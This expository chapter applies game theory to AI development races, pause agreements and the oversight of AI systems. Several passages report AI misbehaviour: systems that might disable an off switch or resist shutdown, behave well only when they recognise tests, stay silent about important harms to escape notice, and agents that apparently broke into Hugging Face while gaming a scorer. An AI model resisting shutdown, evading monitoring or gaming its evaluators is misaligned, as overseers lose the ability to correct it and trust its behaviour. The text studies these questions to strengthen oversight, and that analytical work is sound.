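In the table, *d* is 0.8, assuming the game has a 20% chance of ending in each round and players care about the next round as much as this one.

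| Rounds before the rival responds | *d*^*k* | Does restraint hold at a threshold of 0.5? |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.80 | Yes |
| 2 | 0.64 | Yes |
| 3 | 0.51 | Yes, barely |
| 4 | 0.41 | No |

Slightly less patient players can't tolerate as much delay. At *d* = 0.76, restraint survives a delay of two rounds and fails at three.

The analyst chooses how long a round lasts, so a delay of "three rounds" means little by itself. The probability that the game is still going when the response comes is what matters. If rounds last a month and the chance of an ending is 2% a month, perfectly patient players can tolerate a delay of 34 months.

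Fudenberg and Koh get a similar result without dividing time into rounds. If each firm in their pacing model sees the other's speed at once, the threat of permanent racing can sustain pacing whenever both firms prefer joint pacing to joint racing. A firm that speeds up has no time to build a lead before its rival responds, so there is no temptation left to overcome. (The threat has to be believable, which requires the danger to be low enough that a firm would race against a racing rival.)

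Firms are tempted to race again if rivals see a new capability only when it is deployed. Pacing may then survive only if the lag between developing a capability and deploying it is short enough. Suppose a firm's own progress at full speed raises its profits by 30% a year, its rival's progress at full speed lowers them by 20%, firms discount future profits by 15% a year, and safety research moves at 60% of full speed. As in the earlier example, firms then prefer joint pacing once the disaster risk is above 4% a year. If the risk is a constant 4.5%, pacing survives a lag of up to about eight months under the model's formula. At 5% the limit is 17 months, and at 12% or more pacing survives any lag, because a firm would rather keep to a safe pace even if its rival raced.

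Evaluators who work inside a company can shorten this lag if they are free to report what they see. Fudenberg and Koh give METR as an example. But a report that takes three months to write and redact still leaves a lag of at least that long.

Detection works differently if a firm that stops can't start again. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) studies this case, in which nobody can punish a rival by resuming the race. Each firm needs to learn quickly that its rival has stopped. If monitoring is too slow, there are equilibria in which neither firm ever stops and disaster is certain. But faster monitoring does not always help. If each firm is only moderately confident that the other is rational, it can tempt both to wait for proof that the other has stopped. This destroys an equilibrium in which both would have stopped at once, though still faster monitoring restores it.

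### When the ending is the prize

The grim-trigger condition assumes that players receive no payoff when the game ends. That may suit a market that a regulator could close at any time, but countries racing to build AGI are competing for what they would get when the race ends. Abraham and colleagues therefore extended their one-shot RAND model to cover many rounds. In each round, AGI fails to arrive with probability *p* and the race continues. With probability 1 − *p*, it arrives, the countries receive the payoffs of the one-shot game, and the race ends.

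In the earlier example, the shared loss from racing, *c*, is 10 and a better chance of being first, (0.5 − *x*)(A − B), is worth 16. This gives T = 66, R = 60 and P = 50, so the one-shot game is a prisoner's dilemma. Suppose that neither country earns anything from its research until AGI arrives.

If both countries always pause, each gets 60, whenever AGI comes. A country that cheats gets 66 if AGI arrives in that same round. If it doesn't, the rival starts racing too and the cheater can expect 50. Restraint holds if

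60 > (1 − *p*) × 66 + *p* × 50,

which means that *p* has to be above 6/16, or 0.375.

Restraint is possible because cheating brings a temporary advantage but a permanent danger. The better chance of being first is worth 16, but it lasts only until the rival responds, so its expected value is 16(1 − *p*). The loss of 10 is certain, because both countries will race from then on and AGI will eventually arrive in its riskier form. If *p* is 0.5, a cheater gains 8 on average and loses 10. In the one-shot game, AGI always arrives before the rival can respond, so a cheater gains the full 16.

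The threshold is again (T − R)/(T − P), with *p* replacing the continuation factor, and a delay in detection has the same effect as before. If AGI has a 20% chance of arriving in each round, restraint holds with a delay of four rounds, since 0.8⁴ is 0.41, but fails with a delay of five.

Whether restraint is easier to sustain when AGI is far away depends on what the countries earn in the meantime. Suppose a country that races earns one extra point in every round before AGI arrives, perhaps from selling better products. Restraint then holds only if *p* is between about 42% and 89%. Below 42%, AGI is too likely to arrive before the rival responds, and above 89%, the race lasts so long that the extra income outweighs the added danger. Abraham and colleagues stress the more favourable case, in which two pausing countries earn more before AGI arrives than two racing ones. Restraint can then always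 hold if AGI is distant enough.

The model's most doubtful assumption is that *p* never changes. Abraham and colleagues accept that AGI may become more likely as research accumulates, but leave this for future work. Suppose both countries know that from round ten onwards AGI will have more than a 62.5% chance of arriving in each round. They will race from round ten whatever happened earlier, so racing in round nine brings no extra punishment, and both race then too. The same reasoning applies to each earlier round, so they race from the start, as they do in a ten-month pause. If they are unsure when the chance will pass 62.5%, restraint may last for a while, so forecasts of a precise date for AGI could make a pause harder to keep.

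### Short races and long ones

Evolutionary models lead to a similar conclusion about near prizes. They assume that developers copy whatever strategy has earned others the most, rather than calculate which is best. In *To regulate or not*, Han, Pereira and colleagues (2019) applied this approach to an AI race at a time when they could describe expectations of AGI as unrealistic.

In the main example, two developers race through a series of steps. The faster one earns 4 at each step, and the first to finish earns 10,000. A safe developer spends 1 per step on precautions. An unsafe one moves 1.5 times as fast but risks a setback that wipes out its earnings. Some developers are always safe and some are always unsafe. Others begin safely and then copy their rival's last move, a strategy similar to grim trigger but more forgiving.

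In a race of 100 steps, the final prize is worth 100 per step, far more than the 4 per step a developer earns along the way. Unsafe developers take over unless the risk of a setback is above 78%, although developers as a group would do better being safe once the risk is above 33%. In races of well over 10,000 steps, the prize is worth less than 1 per step, and the safe and copying strategies take over at a 60% risk of a setback.

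Adding the copying strategy doesn't change the outcome of a short race. A copier falls behind in the first step, and a rival that then moves at the same speed stays ahead to the finish. The short race has many rounds, but it fails the third test because the copier responds too late to affect who wins. Having more developers makes things worse, since it takes only one unsafe developer to win.

Han and colleagues find the opposite problem in very long races with a low risk of setbacks, where developers are more cautious than is best for them as a group. They therefore argue that a regulator needs to know the time-scale before choosing rules. Their thresholds are less useful for this than the comparison behind them, between what a developer earns per step and what it gains by finishing first. For a real company, these are the income from its current products and the value it puts on reaching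 AGI first.

Two later approaches give further reasons why restraint might hold or fail. In Fudenberg and Koh's pacing model, firms can react to each other's position throughout the race, so a leader may slow down without giving up the prize. But the title of the 2026 race experiment described earlier states that falling behind drives unsafe development. If so, a copying strategy can break down without a breach, because the losing side cuts corners and the other side then copies it.

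### When the first deployment ends the game

In RAND's model, a player who cheats in one round probably won't end the race in that round. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* covers the final stage of the race, when the first player to deploy AGI ends the game and nobody can retaliate. Economists call this a *pre-emption* model because each player mainly has to decide whether to move before the other does.

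Suppose AGI has a 90% chance of staying under control, deploying it costs 10, and a catastrophe would cost each player 900. The winner takes the whole prize, V. For each player:

- deploying first is worth 0.9V − 0.1 × 900 − 10
- letting the rival deploy first is worth −0.1 × 900.

The expected loss from a catastrophe, 90, is the same in both cases, so it cancels out. Deploying first is the better of the two if V is above about 11, but it has a positive expected value only if V is above about 111. Between 11 and 111, the paper's "suicide region", each player rushes to deploy a system that it expects to leave it worse off than if nobody deployed. Doubling the loss from a catastrophe raises the upper limit to 211 and leaves the lower one at 11.

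A player's confidence in its own safety work strengthens its incentive to deploy first. If it thinks its system is 90% likely to stay under control and its rival's only 85%, deploying first reduces its expected loss by 0.05 × 900 = 45. That is more than the cost of deployment, so the player would deploy first even if AGI were worth nothing to it.

This differs from RAND's finding that a larger shared cost favours restraint because the two models make different assumptions about what happens when a player waits. In RAND's model, if one country pauses, its rival may pause too. In the pre-emption model, the alternative to deploying is being beaten to it, because the paper describes a race already under way with a rival that accelerates by default. The paper contrasts this with a nuclear standoff, where a player who doesn't attack can expect to survive. With the same numbers, a first strike there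 would need a prize of 111, and a worse catastrophe would raise that threshold.

An analyst choosing between the models therefore needs evidence about whether the rival would deploy if the other side waited, and whether the other side would see the rival's preparations early enough to respond. If the rival would also wait, and any preparations would be seen in time, the size of the catastrophe matters again.

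Under the paper's own formula, "warning shots", meaning disasters that fall short of extinction, could slow the race somewhat, although the paper argues that they would not. The size of a catastrophe cancels out of the formula, but its probability still matters because a player can't enjoy a prize it has lost control of. An accident that lowered both players' estimate of the chance of control from 90% to 50% would raise the pre-emption threshold from 11 to 20. Sharing the prize would do more, because the threshold rises without limit as the loser's share approaches one-half and the advantage of coming first disappears.

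### Making a breach slow and visible

A pause agreement can change the results of the second and third tests. Suppose a cheater needs *m* rounds of preparation before its breach brings any advantage, and its rivals respond *k* rounds after the preparations begin. The cheater then receives T for only *k* − *m* rounds, so restraint requires *d*^(*k* − *m*) to reach the threshold. With *d* = 0.8 and a threshold of 0.5, a delay of six rounds is too long if a breach brings an advantage at once. The agreement could meet the threshold by cutting the delay to three rounds or by making every breach need three rounds of preparation. If preparation takes as long as the rivals take to respond, cheating never brings an advantage.

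Arms-control negotiators call this preparation period *breakout time*. The 2015 nuclear agreement aimed to keep Iran about a year away from having enough material for a bomb, so other countries would have time to respond. *AI breakout time*, a post on LessWrong, applies the idea to a pause in AI development.

The most detailed recent proposal of this kind is the "hardwired pause", which a working group led by the statistician William Fithian and the philosopher Wesley Holliday published in October 2026. *Is a “Hardwired Pause” of AI Possible?* (Weinberg, 2026) reports the group's conclusion that a pause of at least ten years is feasible if world leaders want one. Factories would stop making chips that can train advanced models, and governments would gradually replace most or all existing ones with *inference-only* chips, which run approved models quickly but are of no practical use for training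 new frontier models.

Replacing the chips mainly increases *m*. A government that seized every data centre on its territory still could not train a better model. The working group estimates that, without an unforeseen breakthrough in methods, an evader would need a significant fraction of the world's computing capacity for months or years to advance the frontier much. An operation of that size is also hard to hide, which reduces *k*.

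Rebuilding the chip supply in secret would be harder still. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) reports that one Dutch company, ASML, makes all the extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines that advanced chips require, that three firms make the necessary high-bandwidth memory, and that the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC dominates both chip fabrication and advanced packaging. It concludes that a covert factory could not produce frontier AI chips today. *AI breakout time* adds that inspectors can trace the sale of a $400 million lithography machine much more easily than a $40,000 purchase.

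Chips that already exist are a bigger problem during the phase-out. *Is a pause enforceable?*, a summary of *How to Catch a GPU*, says the smallest training runs that enforcement could catch need about 10,000 Nvidia H100 chips or their equivalent, and that active concealment could raise this threshold. If better methods brought a dangerous training run below the threshold, rivals might not find out until the system was in use. *The Closing Window* (2026) points to one way this could happen. Companies and smaller groups keep publishing methods for *distributed training*, which could let a large run continue across many small, untracked sites.

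Leaving the old chips idle would also make the end of a pause more dangerous. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) cites a warning from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, that computing power left unused under an international agreement could lead to very fast progress once the agreement ended. During the pause, the same stockpile would raise T, because a cheater could switch it on. Still, a pause can reduce overall risk even while computing power grows. In the paper's scenario, a 12-month pause at the start adds 0.028 to the accumulated risk while the lab waits and removes 0.201 afterwards. A pause that begins after about month 13 raises the risk overall, because by then the model the lab is holding is itself dangerous.

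Phasing out the chips would weaken deterrence, because countries that had given up their training chips could not retaliate by racing until they had made new ones. They would have to threaten something quicker, such as sanctions or cutting off the cheater's supplies, unless they could restart chip production before the cheater finished.

The working group also assumes part of the diagnosis by considering leaders who would prefer to pause if they were confident either that others were pausing or that they would detect a defection in reasonable time. The first kind of leader has stag hunt preferences, and the second may be a prisoner's dilemma player who fears retaliation. The hardwired pause could work for both, but not for a leader with deadlock preferences, who would refuse to sign. The working group does not try to show which kind of leader is in power.

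### Why past releases are a poor guide

A common error is to assume there will be another round because there always has been one. Suppose an analyst counts 30 major model releases, each followed by another. Laplace's rule of succession, a standard rule of thumb, puts the chance of another round at 31/32, or 97%. With *d* at 0.97 and a threshold of 0.5, restraint would survive a delay of 22 rounds, and the analyst might conclude there is plenty of time to catch a cheat.

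The rule works only if the next release resembles the previous ones. None of those 30 models could do the work of an entire AI laboratory, so their record is weak evidence about a model that can. If there is a 60% chance that such a model gives its owner a lead that rivals cannot overcome, *d* is at most 0.4 for that decision, and grim trigger fails even if rivals detect a breach immediately. The record is also biased if the game would end in a catastrophe that leaves no analysts, because anyone who can count the rounds will find that the game has continued so far.

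The players may not recognise the decisive round when they reach it. *The Closing Window* points out that nobody knows before training what capabilities a system will have, or how to measure whether it could drive catastrophically dangerous AI development by itself. Developers may discover the dangerous threshold only after crossing it. The paper adds that other countries could not verify that a developer had deleted a model that crossed the threshold, so they would have little reason to trust a promise to undo the breach.

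An analyst can ask three questions about the decision instead of counting releases. How much of a lead could one player gain before the others noticed? Could the others still catch up or impose a penalty at that point? Could the player reverse the move in a way the others could check? The answers usually point to a repeated game for a new chatbot version, but they may point to a single round for a system that can improve its successors without human help, even if the same company announces both at the same event.

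People who think of AGI as one finish line may make the opposite mistake and treat every decision on the way there as final. But labs negotiate with the same evaluators before each release, and governments can inspect the same data centres every month. A lab that misleads an evaluator in March may face stricter terms in June if the evaluator has found out and the two are still dealing with each other.

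## Identifying the game between an overseer and the overseen

An overseer and the party it checks may be as opposed as a customs officer and a smuggler, or they may want the same thing, like a surgeon and an anaesthetist with the same patient. Four questions help an analyst to tell which game they are in:

1. Do the two sides want the same outcome?
2. Who moves first, and does the other side see that move before replying?
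3. Can the overseer commit to a policy and keep to it when it would rather not?
4. How often does the overseer judge wrongly?

| Game | Aims | Order of moves | Effect of the overseer's errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inspection game | Opposed | Both at once, unless the inspector can commit first | Missed violations weaken deterrence |
| Off-switch game | Shared, but the AI is unsure what the human wants | The AI, then the human | Bad decisions remove the AI's reason to defer |
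| Oversight Game | Shared, or nearly | Both at once | The human must recognise danger but need not know the best response |
| Delegation-verification dilemma | Users of AI at odds with one another | All users at once | Unchecked mistakes harm other users too |

The question about aims is the hardest to answer, because a company's statements may be strategic and an AI system that can recognise tests may behave well only during them.

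### When the aims are opposed

*Inspection Games*, a survey by Avenhaus, von Stengel and Zamir (1995), traces inspection games to the study of arms control in the 1960s. Suppose a developer has promised a regulator not to use its most capable model internally without certain safeguards. If the developer breaks the promise, it gains 4 if the regulator doesn't inspect and loses 12 if the regulator does. The regulator loses 1 by inspecting and 10 by missing a violation. An inspection always finds a violation in time to prevent harm. The developer's payoff comes first in each cell.

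| | Regulator inspects | Regulator does not inspect |
|---|---|---|
| **Developer complies** | 0, −1 | 0, 0 |
| **Developer violates** | −12, −1 | 4, −10 |

In every cell, one side would gain by switching. If the developer complies, the regulator saves money by not inspecting. If the regulator doesn't inspect, the developer gains by violating. The regulator then gains by inspecting, which makes complying worthwhile again. The only equilibrium is *mixed*, meaning that each side chooses at random, with probabilities that leave the other indifferent between its options.

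If the regulator inspects with probability *p*, violating is worth 4(1 − *p*) − 12*p* = 4 − 16*p* to the developer. Complying is worth 0, so the developer is indifferent when *p* is 25%. If the developer violates with probability *v*, the regulator loses 10*v* on average by skipping an inspection and 1 by inspecting, so it is indifferent when *v* is 10%.

Each side's rate therefore depends on the other side's payoffs, so a larger penalty for violations lowers the inspection rate and leaves the violation rate unchanged. If the developer's loss doubles to 24, violating is worth 4 − 28*p* and the inspection rate falls to about 14%. The violation rate stays at 10% because the regulator's payoffs haven't changed. The regulator now misses more violations (8.6% of the time instead of 7.5%), which cancels out what it saves on inspections, so its expected loss is 1 in both cases. Reducing violations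 requires making inspections cheaper or making a missed violation more costly to the regulator. Halving the cost of an inspection would halve the violation rate to 5%.

People who expect heavier fines to work by themselves assume that the regulator will stay just as vigilant when fines rise. The political scientist George Tsebelis called this the Robinson Crusoe fallacy, because Crusoe had nobody else to take into account.

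However, real inspectors and offenders may never settle into the mixed equilibrium. *Finite Population Dynamics Resolve the Central Paradox of the Inspection Game* (Ishikawa and Fontanari, 2025) simulates limited numbers of citizens and inspectors who copy more successful members of their own group. In this model, penalties suppressed violations when they were heavy or barely larger than the gain from violating, and worked worst in between. When inspectors were extremely scarce, the size of the penalty stopped mattering, and a low initial violation rate led to a population made up entirely of violators. The likely reason is that inspections that find nothing seem wasted, so the few inspectors copy one another until all have stopped inspecting. When violations then spread, there is no active inspector left to copy. This is a risk for an overseer with a small staff and a run of clean reports,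 although real inspectors can do more than imitate.

### Inspections that miss things

An inspection seldom finds every fault. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes an auditor who checks 8 of a company's 20 controls and spots a fault in a checked control 80% of the time. One audit has a 32% chance of finding any particular fault (8/20 × 0.8). The chance of finding it at least once in three annual audits is 69% (1 − 0.68³).

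With the payoffs above, a developer complies if its chance of getting caught is above 25%, so one such audit a year would be enough. If the auditor found only 60% of the faults it checked, the chance would fall to 24% and the developer would break the rules. The three-year figure is reassuring only if the fault stays in place for three years and being caught late still hurts the developer. A developer that can get what it wants within a few months faces at most a 32% chance of getting caught.

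Errors change the regulator's behaviour too. If inspections catch only 80% of violations, the equilibrium inspection rate in the main example rises from 25% to 31%, and the violation rate rises from 10% to 12.5% because each inspection is worth less. False alarms also weaken deterrence, because a developer that complies can still be accused. If one inspection in five wrongly accused a compliant developer, the regulator would have to inspect more than 29% of the time.

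The auditor also needs to know about the system it is checking. *Governing AI Forgetting* (2026) models an operator who decides how thoroughly to remove people's data from a trained model, and an auditor who decides how intensively to check. In this game, the auditor knows the relevant characteristics of the operator's AI, perhaps from the registries that the EU's AI Act requires. Before using the paper's results, an analyst should find out whether a real auditor would know as much.

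### When the inspector can commit

If the regulator can instead commit to inspecting 26% of the time, violating has an expected payoff of 4 − 16 × 0.26 = −0.16, so the developer complies every time. The regulator's only losses then come from inspections, and its expected loss falls from 1 to 0.26. The developer would be indifferent at exactly 25%, so any rate slightly above that is enough.

The regulator inspects about as often as before, but the developer behaves differently because it knows the rate will not drop. *Recursive Inspection Games* (von Stengel, 2014) proves this for a general class of two-by-two inspection games, building on work by Michael Maschler in the 1960s. Commitment also makes penalties useful again. If the developer's loss doubles to 24, the regulator can commit to a rate just above 14%, and its expected loss falls to about 0.14.

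Announcing an inspection rate doesn't commit the regulator to it. Once the developer complies, every inspection finds nothing, and the regulator is tempted to skip the next one. A developer that foresees this will ignore the announcement. Von Stengel suggests using a roulette wheel or another random device whose odds the developer can verify. A law that fixes the rate could have the same effect. So could a team of evaluators already working inside the company, such as METR's at Anthropic, because most of the cost of inspecting is then already paid. The practical test of commitment is whether the overseer has kept inspecting after a long run of clean results.

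*Adaptive Contracts for Cost-Effective AI Delegation* (2026) makes a similar distinction for people who pay AI agents to do work. In some versions of its model, the customer commits to both payments and an inspection rate, and in others only to payments. The second case may be more common, since a contract can fix a price more easily than it can fix how often the customer inspects.

A limited inspection budget can undo a regulator's commitment if the developer can see when the budget has run out. Suppose the regulator can afford only one inspection in the next two quarters. If it inspects in the first quarter, the developer can violate safely in the second and gain 4. If it waits, the developer knows an inspection is coming in the second quarter and complies then. When the probability of inspection in the first quarter is *p*, complying in that quarter is therefore worth 4*p* to the developer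 and violating is worth 4 − 16*p*. The two are equal at 20%, which is the right inspection rate for the first quarter. The developer then complies as long as an inspection remains and violates once it has been used. If the regulator could hide whether it had inspected, it could choose one of the two quarters at random, and the developer would comply in both because each would carry a 50% chance of inspection.

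*Statistical Criteria for Sequential Inspector-Leadership Games* (Avenhaus and Okada, 1992) extends the argument to inspections with false alarms and concludes that, under reasonable assumptions, announcing the procedures in advance still leads the inspected party to comply.

Moving first is not always an advantage for the overseer. Leshem and Tabbach's *Commitment versus flexibility in enforcement games* considers enforcement that can undo harm as well as deter it. The enforcer can then wait to see how serious a violation is and respond accordingly. An analyst should therefore ask what harm the overseer could still undo. A regulator can order a company to withdraw a model from its own servers, but it can't retrieve weights that thousands of people have downloaded. In that case the developer's release can't be reversed, and only a policy set beforehand could have influenced the decision to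 release.

### An inspection game inside training

The opposed party can also be a model in training, if its training rewards something its developer doesn't want. *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction* (Agarwal, Lin and colleagues, 2026) pairs a *solver*, which answers questions, with an *auditor*, which decides whether to check the answers. The solver gets some extra reward for a persuasive wrong answer. The paper does not assume that the solver thinks about rewards, and uses "incentive" to mean only that training makes a behaviour more likely.

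The equilibrium has the same form as the regulator's. If the auditor gains 10 for catching a bad answer and loses 1 for each audit, the solver gives bad answers 10% of the time. If the auditor also loses 2 whenever it flags a good answer, the rate rises to 25%, because the auditor has less incentive to check. A larger penalty for the solver leads to less auditing.

The two models do not settle at this equilibrium when they learn by small steps, and no fixed set of rewards could keep them near a point where the solver behaves well and the auditor rarely has to check. Agarwal and colleagues therefore added a controller that keeps adjusting the rewards to try to keep them there. With Qwen2.5-7B, a small coding model, the method reduced hallucinations on programming problems by up to 52%. This is useful evidence that an overseer's own incentives matter during training. However, the model is weak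 by current standards, so the result is limited evidence about models that can recognise when the auditor is watching.

### When the aims are shared

An AI system that tries to do what its user wants may still be wrong about what that is. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) studies when such a system would let a human turn it off. The AI moves first. It can act at once, bypassing the human. It can propose the action and wait for the human to allow it or switch the AI off. Or it can switch itself off, which is worth 0 to both the AI and the human.

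Suppose the AI thinks its action has a 70% chance of being worth +10 to the human and a 30% chance of being worth −10. The human knows which it is.

- Acting at once is worth 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 10 = 4.
- Deferring to a human who never errs is worth 0.7 × 10 = 7, because the human stops the action whenever it would do harm.

The AI therefore gains 3 by leaving the off switch alone. "The Off-Switch Game" (Hadfield-Menell et al.) proves that deferring to a perfectly rational human is never worse than the alternatives. It is strictly better if the AI thinks the action could turn out either good or bad, because the human's decision then gives the AI useful information.

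If the human makes the wrong decision with probability *e*, whichever kind of action it is, deferring is worth

0.7 × (1 − *e*) × 10 − 0.3 × *e* × 10 = 7 − 10*e*.

This is more than 4 only if *e* is below 30%. The threshold is the AI's own chance of being wrong, so an AI that is 95% sure of itself should defer only to a human who errs less than 5% of the time. An AI that is certain should not defer to anyone who ever errs. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car that is taking a toddler to preschool and should not let the toddler switch it off.

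A human who decides at random is no use to the AI either. If the human pressed the switch half the time regardless of the action, deferring would be worth half of 4. For a more general case, in which the AI's beliefs about the action's value follow a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ², the advantage of deferring over the best alternative is

σ² × (how strongly the human's decision responds to the action's true value) − |μ| × (the chance that the human overrules the AI's best guess).

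The AI has more reason to defer when it is less certain and the human is more discerning. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) drops the assumption of a normal distribution and shows that the AI's choice depends on just five statistics.

Designers have reason not to make AI systems too unsure of what people want. A system that has no idea can't choose a useful action to propose, and Hadfield-Menell and colleagues find that the loss grows when it has more actions to choose from. Their model also assumes that the human's decision is the AI's only source of information. They point out that a real system might disable its off switch, find out more in some other way and then decide for itself.

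Private information can also cause problems. A 2025 study by Garber and colleagues found that even an AI with the right aims may resist shutdown when it and the human know different things.

### Asking and overseeing at the same time

People who supervise AI agents can't follow every step, so *The Oversight Game* (Overman and Bayati, 2025) models oversight as a game in which the AI and the human choose simultaneously at each step of a task. The AI can *play* (go ahead) or *ask*, and the human can *trust* or *oversee*. The human can correct or stop the AI only if the AI asks and the human oversees.

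Suppose a step would do harm worth 20, while asking and overseeing each cost 1. Both sides care about the total:

| | Human trusts | Human oversees |
|---|---|---|
| **AI plays** | −20 | −21 |
| **AI asks** | −21 | −2 |

This is a stag hunt. Both sides want the bottom-right cell, where the AI asks and the human oversees, but either one wastes effort by doing its part alone. The AI should ask if it thinks there is more than a 5% chance that the human is overseeing. Oversight can fail here even though both sides want the same outcome, and threatening the AI would not help.

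Overman and Bayati's main theorem covers cases where a single function tracks what each side gains by changing its own behaviour, and where the human gets no private benefit from being asked. In these cases, if the AI gains by playing instead of asking, the human does not lose. The easiest way to meet these conditions is to give both sides the same reward, but that makes the result true by definition. The theorem is more informative when aims differ slightly. If each side's reward contains a private part of at most κ per step, and each step counts γ times as much as the one before, the human can lose at most 4κ/(1 − γ) when the AI gains by switching to playing. With γ at 0.99 and κ at 0.1, that limit is 40. Small differences in aims can add up over a long task, so the aims must be very close for the limit to be useful.

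The paper also proves that if any safe way of working together exists, one of the safe ways needs the least oversight, and neither side can reduce that oversight further without making things unsafe. A pair can still start in the top-left cell and stay there.

In Overman and Bayati's experiments, training avoided that trap. In the first, an AI learned an efficient route across a simple grid, and they then put lava on the route in three places. The overseer could recognise lava but knew nothing about the AI's goal, and it corrected the AI with random safe moves. After training, the AI reached the goal without touching the lava, and both sides intervened at about 28% of steps, so an overseer who knows only what to avoid can be good enough.

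The second experiment used 144 office and household tasks with ambiguous instructions, such as giving guests access to a smart lock. At risky steps, the AI asked 99.4% of the time and the overseer looked 99.8% of the time. At safe steps, the rates were 3.9% and 2.7%. A second copy of the same language model played the human overseer, and both copies learned from a shared reward that penalised harm. The results show that cooperative partners can learn which steps need oversight, but the experiment did not test whether tired people would check as reliably as the model or whether a deployed AI would share their aims.

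### When the AI knows something the human doesn't

Both sides in the Oversight Game have the same information. *A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry* (Tong, 2026) keeps the same four options, but only the human knows how much she values each outcome, and only the AI knows whether its proposal is sound.

In Tong's example, a warehouse robot proposes to fetch an item quickly from a high shelf. Its sensors show that a bracket is about to fail. The floor operator can't see this and thinks there is a 30% chance of a hazard. Fetching the item is worth 430 to her if the shelf is sound and −840 if it isn't, so she expects 0.7 × 430 − 0.3 × 840 = +49 and lets the robot proceed. She would stop it only if she thought the chance of a hazard was above 34%. Asking her carries a penalty of 100, for example for lost time. The robot foresees that she would approve the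 request, so it doesn't ask, and the stack falls.

Now suppose that the robot asks only when it has found a hazard, and that the operator knows this. When it asks, she infers that the shelf is unsafe and stops the robot. Some operators might accept the damage, so the robot isn't sure that she would mind it, but asking is worthwhile if the chance that she would is above 100/840, or about 12%. In the example, that chance is 50%. The shared understanding that a request means a hazard is worth 0.3 × (0.5 × 840 − 100) = 96 per retrieval, averaged over sound and unsafe shelves.

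An overseer can lose this benefit by treating requests as routine. The robot can also eliminate it by asking every time, because a request then gives the operator no information and she is back at 30%. An analyst can check whether an AI's requests carry information by comparing how often things go wrong after the overseer dismisses a request with how often they go wrong when the AI didn't ask.

Over many rounds, the operator may learn from toppled stacks. The robot could also keep asking while she ignores it, so that she takes the next request seriously. Tong finds that continuing to ask beats always going ahead if the chance that the operator would mind is above 12% divided by the weight of the next round, or about 13% if that weight is 0.9. How best to combine learning from accidents with sending warnings is still an open problem.

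### When the overseers are the problem

Careless checking can also come from a conflict among the people doing it. *The Human-AI Delegation-Verification Dilemma* (Hila, 2026) treats the AI's reliability as given and the users as the players. Each user can accept the AI's answers with little scrutiny, check everything, work through the reasoning themselves, develop the answer together with the AI, or switch between these depending on the stakes.

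Hila describes a society-wide prisoner's dilemma in which accepting AI output takes the place of racing and responsible use takes the place of pausing. Suppose ten analysts share a database that an AI helps to fill. An analyst who checks an entry loses 3 points in effort, and each of the ten gains 1 point from the check. If everyone checks an entry, each gets 10 − 3 = 7. But an analyst who stops checking saves 3 points and loses only 1, so nobody checks and everyone gets 0. Users who would prefer to be careful may also fall behind those who aren't, which Hila calls *lock-in*. If unchecked errors then spread and people lose the skill to spot them, everyone's work gets worse.

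Hila thinks small groups with a common goal more often face a coordination problem, in which each member would disclose and document their use of AI if the others did. Talking may be enough to solve that problem. In the prisoner's dilemma, an institution has to change the payoffs, for example through audits. The analysts' employer would need to impose an expected penalty of more than 2 for each entry an analyst fails to check. It would then be playing an inspection game with its own staff.

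Hila's argument is conceptual and offers no data on how common either situation is. An analyst could collect some by asking users whether they would still skip checks if everyone else were certain to do them. A yes would point to the prisoner's dilemma. If checking also improves when the employer gives people time for it, the AI's aims probably didn't cause the problem.

### Separating shared aims from fear of getting caught

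An AI system may behave well because it shares its overseer's aims or because it expects an inspection. An analyst can try to distinguish these explanations by changing one condition at a time.

| Change | If the aims are opposed | If the aims are shared |
|---|---|---|
| A punishment after the event becomes less likely | More violations | Little change |
| The reviewer becomes more accurate, with the chance of punishment unchanged | Little change | The AI asks more often when it is unsure |
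| The AI privately learns that its plan is harmful to the user but profitable by its own measure | It goes ahead if it expects to escape notice | It asks or stops |

The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face are a partial example. They held back improper answers because they expected the scorer to check for them, as an opposed party would in an inspection game.

None of these comparisons is conclusive if the system recognises the experiment. An opposed AI could ask about minor issues and stay quiet about the important one. The same system may also be cooperative on most tasks but opposed on those where its training rewarded the wrong thing, so the diagnosis should apply to a kind of task rather than to the whole system.

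### The cost of a wrong diagnosis

If a regulator mistakes the developer in the inspection example for a partner and stops inspecting, the developer violates every time. The regulator then loses 10 per period, instead of about 0.25 under a committed policy. The Oversight Game's interface would give no protection either, because an AI that gains from a harmful action can choose to play.

If the regulator wrongly suspects a cooperative developer, it wastes about 0.25 on inspections. If only these losses matter, it should inspect when it puts the chance that the developer is opposed above 2.5%.

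Suspicion can do much more harm when it stops a cooperative party from giving warnings. Tong's robot gains by asking as long as a request lowers its payoff by less than 0.5 × 840 = 420. An overseer that counted every request against the robot, or retrained it to ask less, could push the reduction above 420, and the robot would then stop reporting broken shelves. If losing a cooperative developer's warnings lowers the regulator's payoff by 3 per period, treating the developer as opposed makes sense only when the chance that it is opposed is above 25%, ten times the earlier figure.

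The overseer can often avoid this choice by keeping inspections and warnings separate. It can inspect at random, at a fixed rate, and still treat a request for help as a real warning without punishing the party that made it. An opposed party might then send false warnings to waste the overseer's time or to look trustworthy, so the inspection rate should not fall when warnings come in.

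## Role-play, wargames and simulation

In 1999 New Zealand's government split its electricity generator into three competing companies. Contact Energy, a private rival, wanted to know how the new market would work, so its executives played the generating companies' managers in trading simulations. They behaved so differently from how they expected the real competitors to behave that Contact ignored the result. A Contact manager later said that the exercise had predicted the future, "as we were to find out to our cost", and that game theory had been no help. Green (2002) tells this story in *Forecasting decisions in conflict situations* before testing which methods best predict decisions in real conflicts.

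In the methods described so far, an analyst writes down the players, options and payoffs. In a *role-play*, people act as the players and make the decisions. A *wargame* adds an umpire who decides what their moves lead to, and a *tabletop exercise* is a wargame that the players mostly talk through.

### What a table can miss

In the earlier six-state example, two labs could release a model or wait, and a regulator could block lab A. Someone playing lab B might offer A its own safety tests in return for a delay, an option missing from the table. The regulator and B might together persuade A's cloud provider to withhold computing power, which adds a player and a coalition. If A releases its model, the person playing A might explain afterwards that she expected a block within days and wanted to release before it came. An analyst who saw only the release might have concluded that A wanted the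 market to itself.

Acting also helps with long exchanges. Few people can work out in their heads how B will react to A's proposal, how A will react to that, and so on until the two sides settle. In a role-play, each player only has to choose the next move.

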